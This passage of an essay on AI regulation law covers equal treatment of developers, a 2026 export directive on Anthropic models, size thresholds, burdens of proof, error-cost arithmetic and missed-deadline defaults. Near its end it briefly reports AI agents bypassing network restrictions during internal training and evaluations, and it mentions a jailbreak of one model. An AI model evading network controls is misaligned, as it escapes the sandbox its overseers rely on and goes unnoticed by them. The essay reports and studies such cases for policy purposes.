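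Judicial deference favours whatever the agency decided, whether strict or lenient. In *Baltimore Gas*, it protected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's relaxed view of nuclear waste from challengers who wanted more caution. Supporters of strict AI laws may regret a deferential standard if a later president appoints a regulator who thinks the dangers are imaginary.

People who want a regulator to act against a developer might not get to court at all. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections without its approval. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Constitution also requires anyone who sues in federal court to show a concrete injury, which is difficult for a person who fears a small chance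 of a disaster that would affect everyone. A regulator therefore risks more lawsuits by being cautious than by being careless, because a developer can nearly always challenge an order that blocks its model, while the public can rarely challenge a failure to block a dangerous one.

Congress could reduce this imbalance by making each approval a formal decision and letting outsiders contest it. American law already lets people request a hearing on a nuclear plant's licence if the plant may affect their interests. The same right for AI models would give opponents, and perhaps commercial rivals, a way to delay releases. The hearings would be meant to make review fairer, but if they took six months, developers might reasonably see them as a new restriction on the industry.

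## Equal treatment of developers

A developer that gets a prompt and careful hearing may still complain that officials left its rivals alone. It can appeal to generality or to equal treatment. Generality, the first of Fuller's principles, requires a law to address a class instead of a named company. Equal treatment requires officials to treat like cases alike. A government can satisfy either requirement without the other. Under a general statute, officials might fine one developer for late reports and overlook the same delay at another. If they instead sent identical orders to every developer by name, they would treat them all alike without a general rule.

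A general rule binds lawmakers' friends as well as their opponents. In *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), a case about advertising on delivery trucks, Justice Robert Jackson called general rules the best practical guarantee against arbitrary government. He argued that officials who can pick a few people to burden avoid the anger they would face if they burdened many. This protection is probably weaker in frontier AI than in most industries, because even a rule for every frontier developer in the United States directly burdens only a handful of companies.

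### Westen's objection

Almost everyone agrees that officials should treat like cases alike. In "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that they are agreeing to nothing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the principle applies only once somebody decides which likenesses matter.
2. Deciding this requires a standard for how to treat people, and the idea of equality does not supply one.
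3. Anyone who has the standard can apply it to each person directly, and comparing people adds nothing.

If the standard is "block every model that gives novices real help with biological weapons", and two models give such help, the regulator should block each one because it gives that help. The regulator need not compare the two. Westen concluded that lawyers should give up the language of equality, which he thought was superfluous and confusing.

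*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, illustrates the point with a country where police break up black citizens' demonstrations but not white citizens'. The black demonstrators may well complain of unequal treatment. But a ban on all demonstrations would treat everyone equally and still not satisfy them, because they want their right to demonstrate.

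Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is not enough by itself. Chemerinsky argued that it is still necessary, because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters. This seems right about how complaints against officials usually begin. A developer who sees a regulator block its model and allow a similar one can demand an explanation before anyone has agreed on a standard, and the demand may force officials to state one. Westen still maintained in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that emptiness is part of what the word "equality" means.

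Waldron grants that the real argument is usually about standards, but replies that Westen says almost nothing about how to choose one. He thinks a commitment to equal concern for everyone can help. During the Iraqi missile attacks of 1991, for example, Israel's government said it did not have enough gas masks for everybody and gave them only to citizens, leaving out people in the occupied territories. It could instead have given priority to rescue workers or to people without a sealed room. Officials could have applied any of these three rules evenly. Priority for rescue workers offers something even to people without masks, since a rescuer may save them. Waldron thinks equal concern rules out priority for citizens because it offers noncitizens nothing, but he finds no ready way to choose between the other two rules.

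Equality in this sense rules out some standards but does not determine which of the rest to use, and this holds for AI regulation too. No regulator could justify to the public a rule that exempts developers who praise the president. A regulator could offer everyone a decent reason for comparing models by size, capabilities or safeguards, but these comparisons give different results.

### Which models are alike?

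Suppose a regulator tests three models, recording how many of 100 test programs each can break into with its safeguards off and how often attempts to bypass those safeguards succeed.

| Model | Training compute | Programs broken into | Successful attempts on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlin | 2 × 10^26 operations | 70 | 8 in 100 |
| Egret | 2 × 10^26 operations | 40 | 1 in 100 |
| Finch | 5 × 10^25 operations | 70 | 1 in 100 |

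If the regulator blocks one model, Dunlin, equal treatment requires it to block similar models too, and which ones depends on how it measures similarity. If it compares compute, it must also block Egret, which used the same amount as Dunlin, but may spare Finch. If it compares hacking skill, it must also block Finch, which is as skilled as Dunlin, but may spare Egret. If it compares the strength of safeguards, it may block Dunlin alone, because neither of the other models matches Dunlin in that respect.

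Even if the regulator combines the measures, it cannot say which models are alike until it has a theory of how the harm would happen. It could multiply skill by the chance of getting past the safeguards, which gives 5.6 for Dunlin, 0.4 for Egret and 0.7 for Finch. Dunlin then looks eight times as dangerous as Finch, but this assumes that each attacker has to find a way past the safeguards alone. If the first one to succeed posts the method online, stronger safeguards only delay misuse, and Dunlin and Finch soon become equally dangerous. They are also alike if the main worry is that a foreign government will steal the weights and remove the safeguards.

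The regulator also has to decide how close two measurements must be to count as equal. Waldron notes that objects weighing 15.71 and 16.01 ounces on a laboratory balance both weigh a pound on a grocer's scale, and that the right scale depends on the purpose. A score of 70 on a sample of 100 programs has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A pass mark of 68 would pass a model that scored 70 and fail one that scored 66, although the test cannot reliably distinguish them.

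### The singling-out complaint

The export directive of June 2026 did not describe a class at all. It required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", in the words that the Harvard Law Review essay quotes. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, among others, could do what the reported jailbreak had made Fable do. To show that officials had treated like cases differently, the company would have to establish four things:

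- A rival's model resembled Fable or Mythos in whatever respect led the government to act.
- Officials knew this or could easily have found out.
- They left the rival's model alone.
- No other relevant difference explained their choice.

The third is easy, since The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* observed that the order left GPT-5.5 as the best model people could use. The second is fairly easy too, at least from that evening, when Anthropic published the comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, far exceeded the previous trend in the length of cyber tasks models could complete.

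The first is harder because it depends on what worried the government. If the worry was the attack in Amazon's report, the models were alike, since GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If it was what else a jailbreak of Fable might unlock, the models probably differed, since Fable beat GPT-5.5 on coding benchmarks by double-digit margins. According to Tom's Hardware, the presidential adviser David Sacks argued that a bypass enabling someone to operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. On that view, officials could act before attackers had shown everything the model could do.

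The government could answer the fourth point by citing several other differences, most importantly in cooperation. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A developer that refuses to fix a fault is a worse risk than one that agrees, so this could be a relevant ground for treating them differently. CEPA reports that Anthropic disputes the officials' account. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which would be another relevant difference if officials had evidence of it and relied on it.

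The government could also say that it did not stop with Anthropic. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of trusted partners. This weakens the charge that officials were only interested in Anthropic. But it does not explain why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and a request is much milder than an order backed by criminal penalties.

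Finally, officials can argue that enforcement has to start somewhere, and American constitutional law tends to favour that argument. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of land before connecting her to the water supply, when it asked her neighbours for 15 feet. A claimant in such a "class of one" case must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position, with no rational basis. But in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court gave the example of a police officer who stops only one of many speeding drivers. That driver cannot validly complain of being singled out unless the officer chose on a forbidden ground such as race. Anthropic would probably lose a class-of-one claim, because Fable's greater ability alone is a rational basis for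 treating it differently.

The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how the government acted. Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter" and pointed to personality conflicts and to the Pentagon blacklisting that Anthropic was still fighting in court. That history is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that officials acted from spite. Because the letter gave no reason for the directive, nobody could check whether the same reason applied to other models, and the government could cite Fable's greater ability one day and poor cooperation the next.

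Winning the equal-treatment argument would not necessarily have helped Anthropic, because officials could have ended the unequal treatment by restricting GPT-5.5 too. Anthropic also argued that its rivals would have to halt nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to them. This is an objection to the standard's severity, and it would be equally strong if officials had sent the letter to every developer on the same day.

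Anthropic's customers had a similar grievance. The Commerce Department partly lifted the order for a list of specific entities, all of them American according to Chatham House. A general rule would have described who qualified, such as any operator of a power grid or hospital network that passed a security check, and an organisation the department had overlooked could have applied. The law firm Steptoe wrote that one such access list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it.

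### Regulating large companies

A statute could avoid comparing models by regulating companies instead. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes duties for any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative. The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be, and describes a range from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

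Ball and Ramakrishnan give two main reasons for regulating AI developers as institutions rather than regulating individual models. First, the properties of a single model are a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, and a company can run dozens of small models together. Second, many dangers come from the organisation rather than from any model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates drugs mostly one at a time, because a drug does not change once it has left the factory, but it regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky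 overnight.

With a spending test, regulators would also not have to define what counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, whether it called the latest version a release or an update. A law triggered by dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them, whereas a company can hardly avoid knowing what it spends.

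Anthropic's June framework combines the two approaches. A developer must pass its compute threshold of 10^25 operations and also either the $500 million revenue test or the $1 billion research test. The two tests would treat these invented companies differently:

| Developer | AI revenue | AI research spending | Largest model (operations) | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
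| Established laboratory | $8 billion | $6 billion | 4 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered |
| Rich newcomer, still experimenting | None | $2 billion | 5 × 10^24 | Covered | Exempt |
| Mid-sized seller | $700 million | $400 million | 3 × 10^25 | Exempt | Covered |
| Small specialist | $5 million | $60 million | 2 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt |

The main argument for exempting the specialist is cost. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it would take a sixth of the specialist's research budget but less than 0.2 percent of the established laboratory's. Regulators also have few experts, and Ball and Ramakrishnan want those experts to focus on the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

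But the specialist's model may be as dangerous as anyone's, regardless of the company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread widely, their approach will still be necessary but may no longer be enough. For models behind the frontier, they admit they "do not have any very good answer" beyond spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. This problem could arrive soon. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years, well within the specialist's budget. A size test therefore works best for dangers that appear first in the largest laboratories and give everyone else a few years to prepare.

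Large companies might also try to avoid regulation by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious because there are so few firms to watch.

### Do size thresholds entrench the largest companies?

When Amodei called in June for a government power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The simplest version of this charge fails against a law with a size threshold, because the rules cost Anthropic money and exempt the start-ups it is accused of suppressing. A law without a threshold would protect large companies better.

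A more careful version concerns growing companies. Suppose the law costs any covered developer $30 million a year, and a company with $490 million in AI revenue keeps a fifth of each extra dollar as profit. Once it passes the $500 million threshold, it needs another $150 million in revenue just to pay for compliance. Some companies will stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger rival. Fixed costs also weigh more on the smaller covered firms, since $30 million is 6 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 percent for one that earns $30 billion. The threshold may therefore protect the leaders from their nearest challengers while sparing start-ups that do not yet threaten them.

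Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion. That would reduce entrenchment but leave more models under lighter rules, so how gradually the duties should increase depends on how dangerous those models are. The possibility that Anthropic would benefit is a reason to examine its numbers closely, but it does not show that they are wrong.

### When a class names its members

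Everyone in the industry could list the companies above either threshold. A legislator could even write a law that looks general but applies to only one of them, for example by covering developers with more than $500 million in revenue and headquarters on a particular street.

One useful test is whether membership of the class can change. "Developers that train a model above 10^26 operations" is an open class, since a company can join by training such a model or stay out by not training one. "Developers that released such a model between June 1 and June 15, 2026" is a closed class. No company can enter or leave it, so the law has the same effect as one that names the companies. An open class with one current member is harder to judge. If only one company spends $20 billion a year on research, a $20 billion threshold might reflect a real view about scale or simply be aimed at that company.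 Waldron describes a red-haired party guest who announces that redheads deserve extra cake, and we doubt that the guest would keep to the principle if it favoured someone else. Legislators can similarly be asked whether they would still want the $20 billion threshold if the company's spending fell to $15 billion and a favoured rival's rose to $25 billion.

The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder, laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom Congress considered subversive. A law can be a bill of attainder even if it names no individuals. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made it a crime for a member of the Communist Party to help run a trade union. It held that Congress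 may forbid people with dangerous characteristics to hold such posts, but must let the courts decide who has those characteristics.

Naming someone makes a law unconstitutional only if the law also punishes them. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Court upheld a statute that took custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers. It called him "a legitimate class of one" because other recent presidents' papers were already safe in libraries. Courts ask whether the burden resembles a traditional punishment, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether legislators meant to punish. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit used this approach to uphold a law that barred federal agencies from using products of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, because the law protected government networks. But in *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), a federal appeals court in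 New York struck down a state law that made one electricity company bear the costs of a shutdown at its nuclear plant.

A size threshold for safety duties would almost certainly survive the ban. A statute that named and restricted one model might also survive, if Congress had evidence of a danger peculiar to that model. The ban therefore stops legislatures from taking revenge on a developer but does little else to ensure that laws apply generally. It also did not help Anthropic in June, because courts apply it to legislatures and the directive was a letter from a cabinet secretary.

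### Is equal treatment neutral?

Supporters of strict and lax regulation can easily agree that a regulator should not favour its friends, whether it is approving models or restricting them. This rule protects a libertarian from an official with a grudge, and it protects someone who fears catastrophe from an official who approves a donor's model without proper scrutiny. The justification for this part of equal treatment is therefore about as neutral as the justification for a legal requirement can be.

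Equal treatment stops being neutral when somebody has to write down which grounds are relevant. Anthropic's framework suggests a clause "holding all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards" and forbidding any advantage or disadvantage on grounds unrelated to a model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. This would exclude political grounds, as intended. It might also exclude a developer's refusal to cooperate, which was the government's main defence in June, and its failure to vet employees, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider central. In this clause Anthropic locates the danger mostly in the model, while Ball and Ramakrishnan locate much of it in the organisation, so they disagree about which developers are alike.

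The clause also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own thresholds. If the small specialist and the mid-sized seller built models with identical abilities, only the seller would have any duties. Anthropic can answer that the clause applies only to "covered" models. That is consistent, but it means that size helps decide who must comply and is then treated as irrelevant among those who must. There may be good reasons for this, mostly to do with cost, and people who disagree about the danger will weigh those reasons differently.

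Equal treatment may also affect how much officials regulate. An official who must restrict every similar model or none will sometimes restrict none, because halting a whole industry is far more disruptive than halting one product. Jackson would have counted that as a benefit, and so would most people who want light regulation. People who think each dangerous model adds to the risk would rather the government stop one than none, even if that is unfair to its developer.

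Both sides could still accept a rule that a regulator must state its reason whenever it restricts a model. It would publish the kind of feature it had relied on, leaving out details that would help attackers. Within 30 days, it would check other covered models for the same feature and either treat them alike or explain the difference. The regulator would still have to decide which features matter, but officials could not change their reason afterwards to suit the company involved.

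The duty of equal treatment is hard to apply when the regulator does not know whether two models are alike. Waldron imagines a parent who finds the playroom wrecked and has clear evidence against three of four children. The parent should punish the fourth child too if doubt is resolved in favour of equal treatment, but not if it is resolved in favour of innocence. A regulator is in much the same position when it has found the same dangerous ability in three models and has inconclusive results for a fourth. The principle of equality does not settle whether it should exempt the fourth.

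## Burdens of proof, deadlines and defaults

A regulator with inconclusive test results still has to decide whether to allow a model's release. Any procedure for that decision must settle who has to prove what, how sure the regulator must be, how long it has, and what happens to the model if time runs out. Neither Fuller's list nor Waldron's answers these questions. A statute can allow release unless the regulator proves that the model is dangerous, or forbid release until the developer proves that the model is safe. Either version can be public, clear, general and open to challenge in court.

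The most serious objection to the claim that procedure is neutral is that the side with the burden of proof usually loses when nobody can prove much about a new model. People who have agreed on a fair hearing have therefore left most of their dispute unresolved, because they have not decided who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence, while the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided. Supporters of strict and lax regulation could probably agree to put the burden of production on developers, who have the model, the training records and the engineers, but they disagree about who should bear the burden of persuasion.

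If a statute doesn't say who bears the burden of proof, default rules decide. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, the "proponent of a rule or order" has the burden unless another statute provides otherwise. The Supreme Court held in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that this means the burden of persuasion, and in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the usual standard is "more likely than not". The proponent is the regulator when it seeks an order blocking a model, and normally the developer when it applies for a licence. A drafter who changes "must obtain a licence" to "may be blocked" could therefore move the burden from the developer to the regulator, perhaps without noticing.

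### The cost of each kind of error

Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model costs *C*, that releasing a dangerous one costs *H*, and that *p* is the probability that a particular model is dangerous. Blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *H*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

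*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *C* is $200 million and *H* is $100 billion (both invented figures), the threshold is 0.2 / 100.2, or about 0.2 percent. A regulator trying to minimise expected costs should then block the model even if it is 99.5 percent sure that the model is safe.

The "more likely than not" standard sets the threshold at 50 percent, which minimises expected cost only if *C* equals *H*. The table keeps *C* at $200 million and shows how large *H* would have to be to justify each legal standard. Courts do not define "clear and convincing" as a number, but 75 percent is a common guess.

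| What the law requires | Regulator blocks when *p* exceeds | *H* that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing proof of danger | 75% | $67 million |
| Proof that danger is more likely than not | 50% | $200 million |
| Clear and convincing proof of safety | 25% | $600 million |
| 99 percent certainty of safety | 1% | $19.8 billion |
| 99.8 percent certainty of safety | 0.2% | $100 billion |

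The burden of proof matters much more in a real hearing than the formula implies. Under the formula, a "more likely than not" standard makes the burden decisive only in an exact tie. But a tribunal that hears no convincing evidence either way rarely calculates a probability, and instead rules against the party that had to prove its case.

Two officials can also agree that a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and still disagree about whether to release it. Suppose one thinks a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm and wants to block it. The other expects $1 billion of harm, which raises the threshold for blocking it to about 17 percent, and wants to release it. More tests of the model would not end their disagreement unless the results also changed how much harm they expect a dangerous model to do.

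The lower thresholds are extremely hard to meet. If testers could sample models for danger the way factories sample components for faults, they would need about 1,500 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 0.2 percent. But a new frontier model is a single product with unfamiliar faults, and no tester has 1,500 comparable models. A developer that had to prove safety to this standard would almost always fail, but a regulator that had to prove danger to the 50 percent standard would also fail for most models, including some that should be blocked under the formula.

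### What the formula leaves out

The $200 million may cover only the developer's loss. If a safe model would also have brought its users $2 billion in benefits, *C* rises to $2.2 billion and the threshold rises to about 2.2 percent, eleven times its earlier level.

The formula also treats the model as fixed, although the burden of proof influences what developers build and test. If the law allows release unless someone proves the model dangerous, a developer has little reason to run a test that might reveal a danger. Requiring proof of safety before release gives the developer a strong reason to run the test, but may also lead it to abandon a useful project or move it abroad.

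Estimates of *H* are bound to be poor, because nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe. Uncertainty alone does not change the threshold much. A regulator that thinks *H* is equally likely to be $1 billion or $199 billion can use the average, $100 billion, and get the same 0.2 percent. An error in the average changes the threshold far more. It is about 2 percent if the average is $10 billion and about 0.02 percent if the average is $1 trillion. Someone who counts human extinction as an infinite loss gets a threshold of zero and has to block everything, and most people would conclude that the formula is no longer useful in that case.

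Finally, regulators can delay a release for more testing instead of allowing or blocking it. Suppose *p* is 0.1 percent. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of $100 million and blocking it costs about $200 million, so releasing is better than blocking. But if another month of testing costs the developer $20 million and would catch half of all dangerous models, waiting has an expected cost of $70 million ($20 million for the testing plus $50 million of remaining risk), which is less than releasing or blocking it now. The length of a review can therefore matter as much as the burden of proof.

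### Two rules for a missed deadline

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before public release. CAISI would assess a model's abilities, its safeguards and the resulting risk within a period fixed by statute. If "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints" prevented CAISI from finishing in time, the developer could deploy the model without penalty. The blueprint does not propose a length for the period.

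Even a finished evaluation could not stop a release under this plan. CAISI would recommend changes and the developer would decide whether to make them, though it would have to publish the findings and its response. If a deadline were missed, the public would therefore have less information and the company might face less pressure. OpenAI also has a reasonable case for the rule, because without it an agency that Congress had neglected to fund could halt the industry by accident.

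The plan contains a second, less obvious default. The duty would start only once someone decided that CAISI had enough expertise and staff. Without that decision, it would never start. Khan concludes that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so it would have little force until the agency could keep pace with every frontier release.

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a "full-on licensing regime" because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would test the models. Under a plain approval requirement, unless the statute provides otherwise, a developer may not release a model while the regulator's decision is pending, so delay has the same effect as refusal. Outside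 testers could shorten the wait, but they might develop backlogs of their own, and the regulator would still have to read their reports and decide.

OpenAI and Schiff describe the danger of congressional inaction in similar terms. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blamed it for leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. Lehane (2026), in OpenAI's statement from the same month, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, named "waiting too long" as the greater risk. But if an agency fails to act, OpenAI's rule allows the model's release, while Schiff's blocks it.

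Lehane also wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Read literally, this fits an approval rule better than the blueprint's deadline, which would let a developer go ahead without the government's evaluation. OpenAI could answer that a company's own tests can provide that confidence, and Lehane promised that the company would slow or stop when the risk was unacceptable. But the developer would then judge whether its own model is safe enough.

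### One understaffed agency

Suppose developers submit 25 frontier models a year, of which five are dangerous. The agency has enough staff to evaluate ten, takes them in the order they arrive, and never makes a mistake. On average it will examine two dangerous models and eight safe ones. Suppose also that developers withdraw any model the agency finds dangerous, although OpenAI's plan would not force them to. After one year, the two rules give these results:

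| | Release if the deadline passes | No release without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models released | 20 | 8 |
| Dangerous models released | 3 | 0 |
| Safe models held back | 0 | 12 |
| Dangerous models held back | 2 | 5 |

The officials, tests and models are identical, so the whole difference comes from the default outcome. In effect, the default determines whether the 15 unexamined models are released. The error-cost formula applies to them as a group. One in five is dangerous, so releasing them all is cheaper only if *H* is less than four times *C*, or $800 million in the earlier example. If only one frontier model in 1,000 were dangerous, releasing them all would be cheaper even if *H* were $100 billion.

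Under the approval rule, the backlog would grow by 15 models a year. After three years it would reach 45 models, which is four and a half years of work for the agency. Many would be obsolete long before the agency reviewed them, so developers would stop submitting some models. The law would then work as a quota of ten models a year, which Congress never voted for.

Congress could also make either law stricter or looser by changing the agency's budget. A cut would loosen regulation under OpenAI's release rule and tighten it under Schiff's approval rule. Developers would have good reason to lobby for a well-funded regulator under an approval rule, but much less under a release rule. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the officials who review their products, in return for targets on review times.

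The gap between the rules would narrow if the agency could test the ten most worrying models first. It might then find all five dangerous ones and release the rest without much harm. But it would need to know roughly which models were dangerous before testing them. Developers would also adapt. Under a release rule, several could submit models in the same week, or one could answer the agency's questions slowly until the deadline passed. A statute could pause the clock while a developer owed information, but officials could then keep it paused by asking for more.

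A deadline may also be too short for even a well-staffed agency. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If checking takes longer than the legal deadline, the default will decide nearly every case. The paper also recounts how AI agents bypassed network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. They were not conducting a release review or searching for this problem against a deadline, but they had far better access than a regulator would. A 30-day review that started in May would probably have ended before anyone understood what had happened.

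### What happened with drugs, chemicals and exports

Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, normally within 60 days. The application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, arrived in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it, thought the evidence of safety was weak and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. In late 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the American company withdrew its application the next year. Congress then changed the default so that no new drug could go on sale without the agency's approval.

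Supporters of approval rules can reasonably cite this case. It also shows how much the outcome under a default depends on individual officials. A less stubborn reviewer would have let the drug through, and a reviewer who used the same technique against a harmless drug could have kept it off the market for years.

The United States made a similar change for new chemicals. Until 2016 a manufacturer could generally begin production 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency acted. Congress then required the EPA to reach a decision on each chemical before production could begin. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that, by the EPA's own estimate, the agency had typically completed less than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days since 2017. The change meant that a shortage of reviewers delayed manufacturers instead of letting chemicals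 reach the market with little scrutiny, and the manufacturers' complaints made the shortage hard to ignore.

Officials may also make worse decisions when a deadline is close. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (2008) that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the effect is real, the example of the invented agency above is too favorable, because a rushed evaluator would miss some of the dangerous models it examined.

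The Commerce Department, where the main bills in Congress would put the new regulator, already runs an approval system for exports. In April 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, described a "historic backlog" in its licence reviews, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address* (2026), from the office of Rep. Gregory W. Meeks. They introduced a bill to make the department decide within 90 days. If a law sets a deadline but no default outcome for when the department misses it, an exporter has grounds to complain about the delay but still has no licence.

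Export law also shows that officials can apply a written burden loosely. The Commerce Department reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses a licence unless the exporter gives a good reason for an exception. Congress nevertheless believed that the department had approved large numbers of licences for restricted companies in countries such as China. ArentFox Schiff's *Bill Requiring Commerce to Report Export License Application Information to Congress Proceeds* interprets a bill requiring annual reports on these decisions as a response to that belief. A later bill would make the department publish how its officers apply the presumption. A House committee backed it by 43 votes to 1, according to the Office of Sen. Cramer. An AI regulator required to presume that models are dangerous could likewise approve them freely if its director wished.

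### Procedure as an instrument of control

In "Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control" (1987), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll gave a general account of why legislators care about such details. They argued that Congress cannot easily supervise the agencies it gives power to. Officials know more than legislators and may want different things. Punishing officials afterwards takes time, and the coalition that passed the law may no longer exist. Legislators therefore choose procedures that push later decisions towards the groups that won the original vote. Notice requirements give those groups early warning, rights to participate let them supply evidence, and the burden of proof tilts the result in their favour when the facts are uncertain.

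Their main example of a burden of proof compares the two laws on drugs and chemicals. Congress made drug companies prove that a new drug was safe and effective, but made the EPA prove that a chemical was hazardous before restricting it. They observed that relatively few new drugs reached the American market, while the EPA had restricted almost none of the tens of thousands of chemicals already in use. Drugs and chemicals differ in other ways, so the burden of proof may not explain the whole contrast, but it did make new drugs harder to bring to market and chemicals harder to restrict.

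On this account, the default in an AI law would protect a political victory after the winners lost power. A release rule would protect developers from a later president who appointed a hostile regulator, as long as the regulator had no power to block releases. An approval rule would protect safety advocates from a later president who left the agency empty, but not from one who filled it with people willing to approve everything.

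Procedures do not always have the effects legislators intend. Steven Balla tested the theory of procedural control in 1998 on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors, and found that the comment procedure had not made the agency more responsive to the doctors Congress meant to help. But even a tendency to favor one side is enough to make a procedure non-neutral in effect, since people who expect it to help their opponents have a good reason to resist it. The theory is consistent with procedure being neutral in content, and even depends on it, because procedure is a useful tool of control when legislators can design it to serve almost any policy.

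The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley criticised procedure on different grounds in "The Procedure Fetish" (2019). He wrote largely for supporters of active government, who he thought had come to treat more procedure as a good in itself. They usually argue that it makes agencies legitimate and stops industries from capturing them. Bagley doubted both arguments, because the public also judges agencies by whether they get things done, and well-funded companies can make the most of every extra hearing and comment period. Each added requirement also slows the agency down, which helps those who want it to do nothing. He would keep some procedure, but thought that every requirement should have to be justified against the burdens it creates.

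Bagley's argument applies to individual decisions as well as to ossified rulemaking. If the government must prove its case before blocking a model, each extra hearing keeps the model on sale for longer, whereas under an approval rule the same hearing keeps it off the market, and developers would be the ones objecting to the delay. American environmental review already works in both directions, since it delays solar farms and power lines as well as oil pipelines. Procedure tends to favour inaction, and whether inaction helps the developer or its critics depends on the default outcome. Bagley is right that procedure is not neutral in its effects, but for AI models the bias need not favour light regulation.

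### A truce between friends and foes of regulation

In *Law and Leviathan* (2020), Vermeule and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed procedural principles that both critics and defenders of American agencies can accept. Critics fear arbitrary power, while defenders fear that courts will cripple agencies that protect the public. Drawing on Fuller, Sunstein and Vermeule argued that administrative law already has an internal morality that can answer both concerns. Agencies should follow their own rules, avoid retroactive ones, explain what they do and act consistently with what they have announced. These principles restrain officials and also help them govern well.

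The AI debate gives some support to the view that the principles on Sunstein and Vermeule's list can be justified neutrally, at least between people who accept that some agency will regulate. ARI, which wants the government to set binding safety standards, also wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting models and insists that penalties must not depend on "political whims". Frazier asked for something similar at the libertarian Cato Institute. However, someone who thinks Congress should never give an agency such broad powers gains little from a promise that it will use them consistently.

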